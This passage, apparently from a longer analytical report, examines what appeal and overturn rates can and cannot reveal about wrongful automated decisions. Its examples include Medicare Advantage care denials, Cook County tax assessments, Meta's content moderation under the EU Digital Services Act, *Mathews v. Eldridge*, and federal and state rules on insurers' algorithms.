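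Waiting for a decision can also be a financial risk. Some focus group members said that their doctor's office threatened to send the unpaid bill to debt collectors while the insurer was still considering the appeal. Another member, Oscar, paid for his lab tests without appealing because he was busy and worried about his credit.

### Who appeals, and who does it for them

Michal Horný and Alex Hoagland studied 51,299 denied claims from privately insured adults between 2017 and 2019, according to Medical Economics (2025). Patients with household incomes under $50,000 were less likely to contest a denial, and they won slightly less often when they did. OR Manager's *Low-income patients face uphill battle overturning insurance claim denials, study shows* (2025) gives reversal rates of about 48% for low-income households and 52% for those above $100,000.

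The gap in first decisions is much larger. An earlier study, *Social Determinants of Health and Insurance Claim Denials for Preventive Care*, found that insurers denied 2.11% of preventive care claims from households with incomes under $30,000 and 1.02% from households with incomes of $100,000 or more. Poorer patients would benefit if their appeals succeeded as often as those of richer patients, but most of that difference would remain.

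Poorer people appeal less often, and they win less often when they do. If they appealed less only because it was harder for them, the cases they did bring should be stronger than average and win more often. They may therefore also have less help or less time to argue. Horný suspects that many cannot spend hours on the phone during working hours. According to *Insurance Claim Denials Hit Low-Income Patients Hardest*, education made no difference to success.

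Patients from racial minorities fit the first pattern better. They contested fewer denials than white patients and won more often, but saved less money on average. Their higher win rate could mean that they appealed only when the mistake was obvious, or that insurers made more mistakes in their cases.

Horný realised that doctors and hospitals often drove the appeals, not just patients as first assumed, because they would rather collect from one large company than pursue many patients for small sums. These providers may appeal the denials worth the most money, which are not necessarily the ones most likely to be wrong. Clinics in poor areas may lack the staff to appeal.

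Connecticut's public programme that helps people appeal recovered $4.3 million for patients in 2021, according to the Commonwealth Fund. But such totals include money that some patients would have won back without help, so they do not measure what easier appeals would achieve.

### Property tax appeals in Cook County

Insurers' records contain little about whether people who did not appeal had good cases. Property tax records are more useful because the assessor values every home, and researchers can check those valuations against the prices of homes that later sell, even if the owners did not appeal. *Fairness Drift* (Liu, 2026) uses such records from Cook County, Illinois, which includes Chicago. Owners there can appeal a valuation to the Assessor's Office and then to a Board of Review, whose figure determines the tax bill.

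From 2021 to 2024, owners appealed 13% of 3.7 million yearly valuations to the Assessor's Office, and about half of those who appealed got a lower value. Liu compared homes of the same class in the same township. When one home's assessed value was about 2.7 times another's, its owner was 6.5 percentage points more likely to appeal. If both owners appealed, the owner of the higher-valued home was 23 points more likely to win a reduction, and the average reduction was three points larger. In neighbourhoods with more Black and Hispanic residents, owners appealed less often and hired fewer professionals, but won more often when they appealed.

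Someone who had only the appeal results might conclude that the county mostly overvalued expensive homes. Sales showed the opposite: relative to their prices, cheaper homes had the higher valuations. (A high valuation can itself be the mistake, so some owners of highly valued homes may really have had better cases.)

In 2021 the county introduced a machine-learning model with finer location data for Chicago. Before that, if one home sold for 2.7 times as much as another, its valuation was about 35% lower relative to its price. The new model cut this gap to about 19%. For a $200,000 home, Liu estimates the relative tax saving at roughly $660 a year.

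Wealthier owners could have won that advantage back through appeals, but they did not. Liu measures the improvement as a change in the slope relating valuations to prices:

| Values used | Slope in 2020 | Change after the new model |
|---|---|---|
| Before any appeal | −0.430 | +0.216 |
| After appeals to the Assessor's Office | −0.432 | +0.219 |
| After both stages | −0.433 | +0.216 |

A slope of zero would mean that cheap and expensive homes had the same ratio of valuation to price. The two stages of appeal changed the valuations of about 15% of the homes sold, but lowered valuations by only 1.2% on average across all sales, too little to affect the pattern.

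The middle column is less reassuring because appeals had not corrected the old model's unfairness either, and the county reduced it only by changing the model. The size of the new model's effect is uncertain because Liu could compare only three areas, and the same model brought no clear improvement to the northern suburbs in 2022 or the southern suburbs in 2023. This uncertainty barely affects the comparison between rows, which uses the same homes throughout.

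### What an insurer keeps when few people appeal

Suppose an insurer wrongly denies coverage for 1,000 nursing stays that would have cost it $16,000 each, traditional Medicare's average payment. At the rates the inspector general found for June 2024, patients appeal 18% of the denials, and the insurer reverses 95% of those appealed. It then pays for 171 stays and leaves 829 unpaid, keeping about $13.3 million of the $16 million it owed.

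More appeals would reduce this gain but could not eliminate it, because a reversal only makes the insurer pay what it should have paid at the start. If everyone appealed, the insurer would still keep $800,000 from the 50 appeals it wrongly rejected. Making wrongful denials unprofitable requires a further cost. If *a* is the appeal rate, *r* the overturn rate and *C* the cost of the stay, the penalty *F* for each reversed denial has to exceed:

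*F* = *C* × (1 − *a·r*) / (*a·r*)

| Appeal rate | Stays left unpaid | Amount the insurer keeps | Penalty per reversal that cancels the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18% | 829 | $13.3 million | $77,600 |
| 50% | 525 | $8.4 million | $17,700 |
| 80% | 240 | $3.8 million | $5,100 |
| 100% | 50 | $0.8 million | $840 |

The insurer's real gain would be smaller, because handling appeals also costs money and a patient who goes home too early may need hospital care that the same insurer has to cover. A lower star rating also acts as a penalty, but an insurer can avoid it by conceding early.

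The calculation assumes that every denial was wrong, which nobody has shown. The inspector general's 2019 sample suggested that roughly 10% of unappealed denials were wrong across all services. If that held for the 820 unappealed denials in this example, and every reversal was deserved, 82 patients would have wrongly gone without coverage and the insurer would have kept about $1.3 million it owed. A penalty of about $7,700 per reversal would cancel that gain. A regulator would need an independent re-review to know whether the right penalty was closer to $7,700 or $77,600.

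Some insurers' staff apparently rely on appeals to correct wrong denials. Testimony submitted to the North Dakota Legislature (2025) quotes a physician employed by the insurer Elevance, who described having 10 or 15 minutes for a review and added, "we're told denying things is OK because people can appeal." This is one doctor's remark, reported second-hand. But if reviewers do work on that assumption, they will make more mistakes, and at an appeal rate of 18% most of those mistakes will stand.

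### What remains after a patient wins

A successful appeal changes one decision without lowering the threshold, rewriting the staff rules or reopening the cases of other patients with the same injury. The Minnesota plaintiffs argue in their *First Amended Class Action Complaint* that outside reviewers can restore a patient's benefits but cannot order UnitedHealth to stop using nH Predict. A deployer could still correct the cause after losing appeals, but Robodebt's officials kept averaging income despite repeated losses.

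Winning an appeal also doesn't restore the time lost. Darlene Buckner's hospital appealed on the day UnitedHealth refused to authorize her care after open-heart surgery, and she won the next day. By then, according to the complaint, she had gone home and needed a new referral, which delayed her admission to a nursing facility by several more days. She developed complications and was back in the hospital about a week after entering the facility. KFF notes that many Medicare Advantage plans charge members for each day in the hospital, so even patients who wait there safely may pay for the delay.

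In the Commonwealth Fund survey, 41% of people with a prior authorization denial said it had delayed care, and 28% said a health problem had got worse. These are patients' own judgements, and some of the health problems would have got worse anyway.

A patient may also have to win more than once. The plaintiffs allege that when a patient wins, UnitedHealth immediately asks for updated records and has its staff issue a new denial, repeating this until the patient loses or gives up. Glennette Kell's case is their clearest example. UnitedHealth ended her nursing coverage in September 2023, and she appealed. It sent a second denial on 26 September, one day before the outside reviewer ruled in her favour on the first, and another notice on 5 October. She appealed again, and the same reviewer sided with UnitedHealth. After another operation that November, her doctor again referred her to a nursing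 facility, but she went home because she expected more denials, a decision that no record of denials or appeals would include.

UnitedHealth Group denied the allegations about repeat denials in its September 2026 answer. Insurers have to review long stays periodically because patients recover, and the reviewer's second ruling suggests that Kell's condition or the evidence about it may have changed. But a general practice of issuing new denials within days of losing an appeal would distort the overturn rate. A patient who wins two appeals and gives up after a third denial would add two successful appeals and no failed ones to the count, even though she lost her coverage.

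### Why the court did not make the plaintiffs finish their appeals

Medicare law normally requires patients to complete every stage of appeal before they sue over benefits, a rule called exhaustion. None of the Minnesota plaintiffs had done so. They argued that they were challenging how UnitedHealth made its decisions, not the denials themselves. Judge Tunheim held that the rule still applied because their claims arose from a refusal of benefits, but he excused them from it (U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota, *Memorandum Opinion and Order*, 13 February 2025).

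Courts use three tests to decide whether to do this. The first is whether the claims are separate from the claim for benefits, and Tunheim found that they were not. He relied on the other two, noting that the appeals court above his had never settled whether plaintiffs must satisfy all three.

Patients whose coverage ends during treatment often have to pay for the care themselves or go without it while they appeal. The harm can be irreparable, because paying the benefits later would not reverse a worsened injury or a death.

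The other was futility. Tunheim relied on allegations that UnitedHealth issued new denials whenever patients won and paid the few claims that got close to the final stage. Together, these practices would make it virtually impossible for any patient to finish the process. Exhaustion is supposed to let an agency correct its own errors and build a record for the courts, which it can't do if nobody can finish the process.

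Tunheim had to accept the allegations as true at that stage, so he did not find that UnitedHealth had done either thing, and the company denies both. An insurer might also pay a late appeal because it has looked at the case properly for the first time and realised its mistake. Six weeks after the ruling, UnitedHealth again listed exhaustion among its defences, according to the *Plaintiffs Response to Motion to Amend* (2026).

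### Appeals written by AI

Several organisations now use AI to make appeals easier. Counterforce Health, a nonprofit, offers a free service that checks a patient's uploaded denial letter and plan documents against medical literature, clinical guidelines and appeal rules. It drafts an appeal letter in under two minutes, according to the HealthWell Foundation (2026), and the patient can edit the draft before sending it. Claimable charges $50. To prevent invented citations, it limits its software to a selected collection of studies, laws, policies and earlier appeals, so it covers only 28 conditions and 90 treatments, according to PYMNTS's *Insurance Denials Meet Their Match in AI-Powered Appeals*.

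Claimable reports that about three in four of its users get their denials reversed. Counterforce's founder told GrepBeat (*Durham-Based Counterforce Health Uses AI to Appeal Insurance Claim Denials*, 2025) that insurers approve over 50% of appeals written with its tool, compared with 40% of appeals in general. These figures don't show how much the software helps, because people who seek out such a tool may be more determined than other appellants, and Claimable chooses which treatments to cover.

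Making appeals easier could still help test whether selection explains a high overturn rate. In both hypothetical worlds, 94% of appealed denials were overturned, but 130 of 1,000 denials were wrong in world A, where mostly people with good cases appealed, and 940 were wrong in world B, where people appealed at random. If a free tool persuaded 90% of wrongly denied people and half of rightly denied people to appeal, the overturn rate would fall to 21% in world A and rise to 97% in world B. So if an easier process leads many more people to appeal and the overturn rate stays high, selection was not the main reason for the high rate.

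Better letters complicate this test because they may win weak cases as well as strong ones. A trial could separate the effects by randomly assigning people with new denials to receive the AI tool, a simple pre-filled appeal form, or no help. Suppose that out of 1,000 people in each group, 115 appeal and 93 win without help, while 400 appeal and 293 win with the form. The form would have produced 285 extra appeals and 200 extra wins, a success rate of 70% among people who would otherwise have accepted the denial. If it produced only 20 extra wins, most of those people would have been right to expect a loss, at least by the reviewers' standards. Any further wins in the AI group would reflect both the better letters and any additional appeals.

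However, insurers may change how they review appeals. Jennifer Oliva, a law professor at Indiana University, has warned of an "AI arms race" in which insurers answer these tools with more AI, according to WABE's *AI-powered tool Claimable helps patients fight insurance claim denials*. Bokhari, who speaks for Claimable in the same report, replied that insurers were using AI against patients first. If Medicare Advantage members had appealed every denial in 2024, insurers would have faced nearly nine times as many appeals. Some might have approved more requests initially to avoid the work. Others might have had software draft appeal rejections for a doctor to sign, and their overturn rates could have fallen even though their first decisions were no better.

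## Appeals and threshold changes on online platforms

Online platforms already handle as many appeals as AI-written letters might bring to insurers. Users have contested 165 million moderation decisions through platforms' own complaint systems since the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) began to apply, and platforms reversed 30% of them, according to the European Commission. The DSA requires large platforms to publish how much they remove, how many people complain and how often complaints succeed. Most of the initial decisions are automated. In the EU in the first half of 2025, software made 81% of Facebook's 23.8 million removals of posts and other unpaid content, and 97% of its 109 million account terminations, according to Meta's *Digital Services Act Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025).

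Platforms sometimes announce a change of settings. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, announced in January 2025 that it would remove less content, whereas EviCore's "dial" became public because former employees described it to reporters.

### Meta's higher bar for removal

According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025), the company raised the thresholds of its automated systems, so that they needed more confidence that a post broke the rules before removing it, and Meta sometimes required several layers of review. It also switched off systems that made too many mistakes, gave others more information, and relied more on users to report less serious violations before it acted. Meta estimated that one or two of every ten removals in December 2024 may have been mistakes, excluding its actions against large spam attacks.

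Meta says its mistakes in the United States halved between the last quarter of 2024 and the end of March 2025. By August, its *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) put the fall at more than 75%. Removals, appeals and restored posts fell too.

Halving the number of mistakes is easier than halving the error rate, because a platform can do it by removing fewer posts. A platform that removes 100 million posts and gets 15% of them wrong makes 15 million mistakes. If it removes only 50 million at the same error rate, it makes 7.5 million. Fewer people wrongly lose posts, which is a real gain, but the software is no better at recognising violations. Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes* noted that Meta had not explained how it calculated the reduction in mistakes, and that spam removals had dropped from 730 million to 366 million over the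 same period. Meta's *False Positive Volume* (2025), a guide to how the company counts wrong removals, notes that more removals mean more mistakes even when accuracy stays the same.

Meta began publishing its error rate directly in December 2025, as "precision", the percentage of removals that were correct. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) put precision above 90% on Facebook and above 87% on Instagram. That still meant more than 36.5 million wrong removals on Facebook and 16.2 million on Instagram, as Nightingale reported in *Meta touts reduction in policy enforcement 'mistakes'*. The latest averages, from Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026), are about 91% and 92% respectively. So roughly 9% of Facebook's removals are now wrong, compared with 10–20% across Meta before the change. That could be a small improvement or a halving, and the two estimates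 may not cover the same kinds of removal.

To measure precision, Meta's reviewers relabel samples of removed content, sometimes with two people labelling each item and a third breaking ties, according to Meta's *Precision* (2025). Like the inspector general's sample of Medicare Advantage denials, this directly estimates the share of denials that were wrong, but it isn't independent, because Meta chooses the labellers and writes their rules.

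### What the change cost other users

Meta also estimates prevalence, the share of content views that go to posts that break its rules. For violent and graphic content on Facebook, its reports, including *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), give these figures and reasons:

| Period | Prevalence | Meta's explanation for the change |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2024 | 0.06–0.07% | |
| Early 2025 | about 0.09% | More people shared such content, and Meta was working to reduce mistakes |
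| Spring 2025 | higher, no figure given | Changes made to reduce mistakes |
| Summer 2025 | 0.19–0.20% | Largely new reviewer training and procedures, which affect how samples are labelled |
| Late 2025 | 0.15–0.16% | Adjustments to automated detection |
| Spring 2026 | 0.20–0.21% | Real-world events |

The spring 2025 entry is the most useful because Meta attributed the increase only to its own loosening, and said it had taken steps to limit the increase. The overall tripling is much weaker evidence because Meta changed its measurement during that period. Bullying and harassment also rose slightly on Facebook in early 2025, from 0.06–0.07% to 0.07–0.08%, which Meta attributed to a spike in March. Most other categories stayed about level, so the harm seems to have been modest and concentrated in a few kinds of content.

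An insurer setting a threshold weighs patients' losses against its own money, while Meta weighs the interests of one group of users against another. A higher bar for removal protects people who post but exposes readers to more harmful content, so it is harder to say which setting would be tuned "against users". Meta also has commercial interests, but its figures do not show how those interests affected its choice.

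The figures also can't show how much of the improvement came from the thresholds, because Meta made the other changes at the same time. They don't show whether the old setting was a mistake or whether Meta deliberately chose to remove too much. They do show that the number of wrongful removals was partly under Meta's control, since it set out to reduce them and reports that it did.

A bug can also cause a sudden change in errors, without any decision by the platform. In the last quarter of 2025, a bug more than doubled the number of wrong removals for what Meta called "a very brief period." An outsider who saw only the jump might have suspected a stricter threshold.

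Meta watches for such jumps partly through appeals, which is a sensible use of overturn rates. After launching an automated tool, it monitors how many people appeal and how many win. If the numbers look abnormal, engineers may investigate, and for an AI tool they either have people check a sample of its recent decisions or retire it.

### Complaints and reversals in the EU

The Facebook figures below come from Meta's report for the first half of 2025. The other figures cover the second half and come from the platforms' DSA filings, which Maynard compiled in *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers*.

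| Platform | Complaints | Share reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook, removed posts | 2.25 million, against 23.8 million removals | 35% |
| Facebook, terminated accounts | 3.80 million, against 108.7 million terminations | 23% |
| TikTok | 15.4 million | 46% |
| YouTube | 7.0 million | 10% |
| Amazon | 427,000 | 67% |

TikTok removed about 112 million items in the EU in the same half-year, according to Global Dating Insights' *TikTok*. The complaints to TikTok may also concern suspended accounts and other restrictions, so the implied appeal rate of 14% is only rough.

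The last column is a poor basis for ranking the platforms' accuracy. YouTube imposed 1.5 million suspensions for "manifestly unfounded complaints" in those six months, far more than any other platform. If many of its complaints are unfounded, its 10% figure reflects who complains as much as how well it moderates. Amazon's sellers, by contrast, have income at stake and good reason to prepare a case.

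Even within Facebook, the overturn rate is a poor guide to how many removals were wrong:

| Reason for removal | Removals | Appeal rate | Overturn rate | Restored posts as a share of removals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | 1,577,212 | 2.6% | 94% | 2.5% |
| Hateful conduct | 923,388 | 21% | 12% | 2.5% |
| Adult nudity and sexual activity | 2,884,181 | 14% | 55% | 7.6% |

By overturn rate, cybersecurity removals look eight times as bad as hateful conduct removals. But complaints led Meta to restore the same share of both, 2.5%. People rarely contest a cybersecurity removal and nearly always win when they do, while people whose posts Meta removed as hateful complain often and usually lose. (Some complaints concern removals from an earlier period, so the percentages are approximate.)

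Meta also publishes an "automation overturn rate", the share of all automated actions that it later reversed, whether or not anyone appealed. The rate was 4.1% for Facebook and Instagram together, but it isn't comparable with the 35% because it covers more than appealed decisions. Meta calls the rate only "directionally" accurate, because some restored posts did break the rules and some wrongly removed posts are never restored.

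Meta publishes both an overturn rate and a precision estimate, so we can estimate roughly how strong selection into appeal is on Facebook. If 10% of removals are wrong and 35% of complaints succeed, people whose posts Meta wrongly removed are about five times as likely to complain as people whose posts it rightly removed. If 20% are wrong, they are about twice as likely. The calculation combines EU complaints with a worldwide error estimate from a different period, and it treats every restored post as a mistake. Still, it suggests that selection can more than triple the apparent error rate even when the difference in likelihood of complaining is far smaller than the hundredfold difference in world A.

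Evidence submitted after the first decision, which health insurers favour as the explanation for their reversals, probably matters less on Facebook. The Commission has preliminarily found that Meta's complaint system does not let users add explanations or supporting evidence, according to Slaughter and May's *Commission makes preliminary finding that TikTok and Meta may have breached DSA*. Meta denies breaching the DSA. If the Commission is right, the second reviewer mostly sees what the first one saw, and a reversal means that two reviews of the same post reached different results. Half of all complaints from people who posted content or owned accounts also get a decision within 0.9 hours, which leaves little time for new inquiries.

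Platform records have a big advantage over insurers' records because they include appeals against leniency. Someone who reports a post can complain if Facebook leaves it up. In the first half of 2025 people made 1.94 million such complaints about ordinary posts, and Facebook then removed the content in 10% of cases. The gap between 35% and 10% may mean that Facebook errs towards removal, or only that people who report posts bring weaker complaints. An outside body that reviews both kinds of dispute found the opposite pattern.

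### Outside rulings and missing files

The DSA also lets users take a dispute to a certified body outside the platform. Users pay little or nothing, and the body's rulings do not bind the platform. One of the largest of these bodies is Appeals Centre Europe, based in Dublin, which covers Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, YouTube and two smaller services.

When the centre accepts a dispute, it asks the platform for the content. If nothing arrives within 30 days, it may issue a default ruling for the user without having seen the post. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report April 2025 to March 2026* (2026) counts the two kinds of ruling separately:

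| Rulings counted | Against the platform | Total | Overturn rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content reviewed | 1,714 | 2,907 | 59% |
| Default | 7,378 | 7,378 | 100% |
| Both | 9,092 | 10,285 | 88% |

Including defaults raises the overturn rate from 59% to 88%, although a default involves no judgement about whether the post broke the rules. The increase is largest for suspended accounts. The centre reviewed the content in fewer than 150 of these cases and sided with the user in 35% of them. Roughly 5,000 defaults also concerned suspensions, judging by the centre's totals for other disputes, and including them would raise the overturn rate for suspensions to about 98%.

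The 59% isn't a safe estimate for the unseen cases either, because the platforms decide which files to send. If they mainly send the ones they expect to win, they would lose a larger share of the rest. Even if every ruling was correct, the centre's rulings on content show only that between 17% and 88% of all these decisions were wrong.

Meta supplied content in fewer than 100 of more than 4,600 eligible disputes over suspended Facebook and Instagram accounts. Platforms sometimes told the centre that they couldn't find the material. A company that can't find the post behind a suspension can't properly recheck the decision, though the missing content doesn't show that the suspension was wrong.

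The same problem affects other dispute bodies. *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement* (Eder, Russo and colleagues, 2026) reports that 84.4% of concluded proceedings at User Rights, in Berlin, went against the platform's original decision. The rate was 72.1% in cases where the body reviewed the substance. Eder and Russo work for User Rights. Across all large platforms, Maynard found that 85.5% of the 7,770 outside disputes decided in late 2025 went against the platform, and took this to mean that users prevail almost six times out of seven. Much of that success probably comes from missing files. Winning also may not restore a post. At User Rights, the final outcome matched the body's recommendation in nearly 90% of TikTok cases but only about 13% of Meta cases.

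Among the cases where Appeals Centre Europe saw the content, it overturned 52% of decisions to remove a post and 63% of decisions to leave one up. Platforms lost most disputes in both directions, which fits better with inconsistent moderation, users picking strong cases, or both, than with a threshold that is simply too strict. Three civil society groups with expertise in picking cases brought more than 1,000 of the roughly 2,100 reviewed disputes over posts left up. They won 68% of them, compared with about 58% for everyone else.

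### Reversals after a fuller investigation

Sellers on shopping platforms can usually send documents with an appeal, so new evidence matters more there than on Facebook. *Reviewing the Reviewer*, by researchers at Amazon and Purdue University, looked at appeals that a second reviewer examined after a first had rejected them. In a test set of 27 cases, the second reviewer overturned 19 rejections, or 70%. Those 19 took more than twice as many investigative steps as the other eight, which supports the view that some reversals come from better investigation rather than bias in the first decision.

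The second reviewer might check an invoice with a supplier or ask a warehouse about its stock, which the first had not done. In one case, a customer had received food three months past its expiry date. Over 107 days, the seller produced purchase orders, stock records and a warehouse inspection, and the final review found one defect in 4,523 transactions. The complaint was true, but the seller won because the incident was judged to be isolated.

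But 27 cases from one company is a very small sample, and only eight of them ended without a reversal. The 70% isn't typical even of that company's appeals, since second reviewers reinstated sellers in only 48 of 136 cases (35%) when the researchers later ran their software alongside live reviews. It is also unclear whether more checks lead to reversals, because a reviewer inclined to overturn a colleague may do more checks, or write more of them down, to justify it. The step counts may not match exactly what the reviewers did, since one of the study's tables labels them as the software's own.

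A fuller investigation does not necessarily clear the deployer either. The researchers attribute much of the first reviewers' inconsistency to the company's own operating procedures, which overlapped and were often ambiguous.

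## Legal duties to decide each case individually

Judges had to weigh overturn rates long before platforms published any. The US Supreme Court did so in *Mathews v. Eldridge* (Powell, 1976), a case brought by George Eldridge, whose Social Security disability payments the government stopped in 1972. A state agency had sent him a questionnaire, collected reports from his doctor and a psychiatric consultant, and concluded that he was no longer disabled. He could answer in writing before the payments stopped, but he could get a hearing only afterwards. Eldridge argued that the constitutional guarantee of due process entitled him to a hearing first.

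His supporters pointed to how often such decisions failed on appeal. The two sides counted the same reversals in different ways:

| Rate | What it counts |
|---|---|
| 58.6% | Reversals as a share of the reconsidered decisions that people appealed further |
| 12.2% | Reversals at every stage as a share of all denials |
| 3.3% | The same, without reversals at the first stage of appeal |

The Court preferred the rates based on all denials and said that Eldridge's supporters had overstated the problem by looking only at appeals. It was right to change the denominator, but calling the 12.2% the "overall rate of error" was too generous to the government, because nobody had checked the denials that people accepted. If every reversal was correct, at least 12.2% of all denials were wrong.

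The 3.3%, the smallest of the three rates, leaves out reversals at the first stage because these typically took only two months. The people it counts were harmed most, because they went more than a year without payments while waiting for a hearing. Out of 1,000 denials, about 89 people would have lost two months of payments each and 33 would have lost at least twelve months each, so the people in the 3.3% account for roughly two thirds of all the months of wrongly withheld payments.

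Powell set out three factors for deciding how much procedure the Constitution requires: what the person stands to lose; the risk of a wrong decision under the existing procedure, and how far further safeguards would reduce it; and the government's interest, including the cost of those safeguards. Overturn rates are imperfect evidence of the risk of error, because the court needs to know how many wrong decisions an earlier hearing would have prevented, and some reversals depend on evidence that did not exist at the time of the original decision.

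The Court discounted the figures mainly because claimants could add evidence at any stage, and 30% to 40% of appealed cases involved a new medical examination. It therefore treated reversal rates as relevant but "certainly not controlling". The argument is sound but incomplete, because an earlier hearing might have prompted some of the same examinations before anyone lost money.

Eldridge lost because the Court thought that doctors' written reports were usually reliable enough, that disabled workers were less likely to be destitute than people on welfare, and that hearings for everyone would be expensive. Justice Brennan dissented, noting that the Eldridges had lost their home to foreclosure and that the whole family was sleeping in one bed, harms that back payments would not have undone.

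In *Mathews*, Powell wrote that the risk of error "as applied to the generality of cases" shapes due process rules, so a procedure that works for most people can be constitutional even if it fails someone like Eldridge. The Due Process Clause also generally doesn't restrain private companies. People challenging an insurer's algorithm therefore often rely on a statute, regulation or contract that specifically requires the insurer to decide each case on the person's own facts.

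### What a claimant has to prove

A duty of this kind, to make an individualized determination, changes the evidence a claimant needs:

| Claim | What the claimant must show | What an overturn rate adds |
|---|---|---|
| The denial was wrong | She met the criteria for the benefit | Almost nothing about her own case |
| The deployer tuned the system | Its choices shifted decisions against people like her | A little, alongside better evidence |
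| Nobody decided her case individually | Her own facts did not determine the result | Very little, unless the reasons for reversals are known |

A patient can win on the last claim even if she was ready to go home and the insurer wanted to treat her fairly. She can lose on it after a plainly wrong denial if a doctor read her whole file and misjudged it. If she wins, she may get only a new decision, which could be another denial.

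It is hard to define when her facts determine the result. A forecast of her stay also uses facts about her, such as her age and diagnosis, so it isn't enough to say that the software ignored her. A better test is whether the decision would have changed if the relevant facts had been different.

Suppose an insurer's program predicts that each of 200 patients with similar fractures will need 17 days of care. On day 17, 100 of them can stand unaided and 100 can't. If the insurer stops paying for 84 of those who can stand and 81 of those who can't, the patients' condition made almost no difference, and a court could find a breach of the duty to decide each case individually without working out which of the 165 denials were wrong. If the insurer instead stops paying for 90 who can stand and 15 who can't, their condition clearly mattered, though some of the 15 denials may still have been wrong.

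Appeal files can help show whether a case was decided individually, but only if reviewers give reasons. A reversal based on a therapist's note suggests that the first reviewer never considered the note if it was in the original file, but not if it was written the week after the first decision. An overturn rate counts both kinds of reversal without distinguishing between them.

Robodebt's averaging fails the test badly because it assigned the same fortnightly pay to any two people with the same yearly income, regardless of when they earned it. The surviving contract claim in the Minnesota case against UnitedHealth rests on a similar idea. The plaintiffs say the company promised them a clinician's decision but gave them a forecast instead.

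### The Medicare Advantage rules

CMS adopted such a duty for Medicare Advantage in April 2023, and it has applied since January 2024. The regulation (42 CFR 422.101) requires an insurer deciding whether care is medically necessary to consider the patient's medical history, physician's recommendations and clinical notes. It also allows the insurer to refuse basic benefits only on permitted grounds. A related rule (422.566) requires a clinician to review each medical-necessity denial.

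Insurers asked whether this rule banned algorithms. CMS's *Frequently Asked Questions related to Coverage Criteria and Utilization Management Requirements* (2024) says that software may assist with a decision, but that an algorithm breaks the rule if it decides coverage from a larger data set instead of the patient's own history and notes. For example, an insurer may predict a patient's length of stay, but "that prediction alone cannot be used" to end post-acute care. The patient must no longer need that level of care on the day coverage ends, and the insurer can establish this only by reassessing her before it sends the termination notice.

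The word "alone" seems to leave a loophole, because a reviewer could add one sentence about the patient to a forecast and call it a reassessment. The requirement to reassess the patient first is harder to evade, because an auditor can compare the date of the last assessment with the date of the notice, then check whether the assessment supports the decision. A reviewer can't defend the decision by showing that the forecast is accurate if the patient's therapist last reported that she can't climb out of bed.

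The guidance doesn't stop insurers from using a forecast to decide when to reassess someone. UnitedHealth says it uses nH Predict partly for this, and more frequent reviews mean more chances of a mistake. CMS also says insurers can't use AI to shift their published coverage criteria over time. That rule doesn't seem to cover a setting like EviCore's "dial", which changes how many requests people review but not the criteria.

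The memo also affects how to read appeals against early cut-offs. In the fast-track process, the insurer has to prove that ending coverage was correct and give a specific explanation. If it never reassessed the patient, it should lose even if she no longer needed the care. A reversal may therefore mean that the insurer failed to prove its case, which is good evidence that it broke the individual-assessment rule but weaker evidence that the patient qualified.

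To enforce the rules, CMS planned audits in 2024 of insurers covering about 88% of Medicare Advantage members. Physicians would review denied requests to check whether insurers had followed Medicare's coverage criteria, so the audits, unlike appeals, could find wrong denials that nobody had contested. CMS can demand a corrective plan, impose fines or suspend enrolment. Yet in June 2024, insurers were still reversing 95% of the skilled nursing denials that people appealed. This suggests that adopting the new rules had not been enough to fix the initial decisions, though it doesn't prove that insurers ignored the rules.

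### What CMS has changed since

CMS proposed a further rule in November 2024 that included "guardrails" for AI and clearer limits on insurers' own coverage criteria (CMS, 2024). The new administration finalised the rule in April 2025 without either. CMS's *Contract Year 2026 Policy and Technical Changes to the Medicare Advantage Program* (2025) lists the AI guardrails among three provisions that CMS was not finalising, and the American Hospital Association (2025) reported that CMS had deferred the provisions on internal criteria until later rulemaking.

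CMS's April 2025 decision left in place the 2023 rule that limits plans' use of algorithms and requires them to assess each patient. The guardrails it abandoned were mainly about discrimination. Patil and Graham, in *The Trump Administration's First Regulatory Action on Medicare Advantage*, say these guardrails would have barred plans from discriminating against members when using AI for prior authorization. They list two other omissions: clearer information about insurers' internal rules and more detailed reporting of each plan's prior authorization decisions. For detecting deployer tuning, this missing data may matter more than the guardrails.

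The same rule strengthened appeals. It confirmed that patients can appeal a refusal made while they are already receiving care, and that insurers must notify the provider if the provider requested the care. Insurers also can't reopen a hospital admission they have approved, except for obvious error or fraud. Some insurers had been describing refusals to pay for hospital care as "payment" reviews outside the appeals rules, an argument CMS had already rejected in its 2024 memo. If insurers now record more of these refusals as denials, the published counts of denials and appeals could rise even if insurers are no stricter.

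In April 2026 CMS removed another source of evidence. Insurers' utilization management committees, which review prior authorization policies each year, had to include a health equity expert and publish an annual analysis. The *Contract Year 2027 Medicare Advantage and Part D Final Rule* (2026) dropped both requirements as part of a programme to reduce regulatory burdens. The advocacy group Medicare Rights called the loss of the analysis unfortunate.

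The analysis was to compare how prior authorization affected members with and without certain social risk factors, such as a disability. According to APTA (2025), which represents physical therapists, the analysis had to use totals across all items and services. Those totals would probably have hidden a problem with a single tool, just as UnitedHealthcare's overall denial rate barely moved while its post-acute denials more than doubled. A breakdown by service would have been much more useful, and CMS proposed requiring one in November 2024. It left that change out of the April 2025 rule, and a year later it dropped the analysis altogether.

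On 20 November 2026 CMS proposed a much larger overhaul for 2028. It would cut star-rating payments to insurers by more than $100 billion over ten years, according to *CMS proposes $100B cut to Medicare Advantage star ratings pay* (Parduhn, 2026). If insurers earn less from good ratings, losing before the outside reviewer will cost them less, and they may concede fewer appeals. Overturn rates could then fall even if the first decisions don't improve.

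### State laws on insurers' algorithms

California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, applies a similar duty to the health insurers the state regulates. A tool they use to judge medical necessity must consider the patient's own clinical history and circumstances, and may not base its result solely on a group data set. Only a physician or other qualified professional may deny care as medically unnecessary. The law doesn't help most of the patients discussed so far, because federal law overrides state rules of this kind for Medicare Advantage. SB 1120 also doesn't cover employers that pay their workers' claims themselves.

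Other states have drawn the line in different places:

| State law | Main restriction |
|---|---|
| Maryland, HB 820 (2025) | Close to California's, including the bar on relying solely on group data |
| Nebraska, LB 77 (2025) | An algorithm may not be the sole basis for denying care |
| Arizona, HB 2175 (2025) | A medical director must review each denial and use independent judgement |
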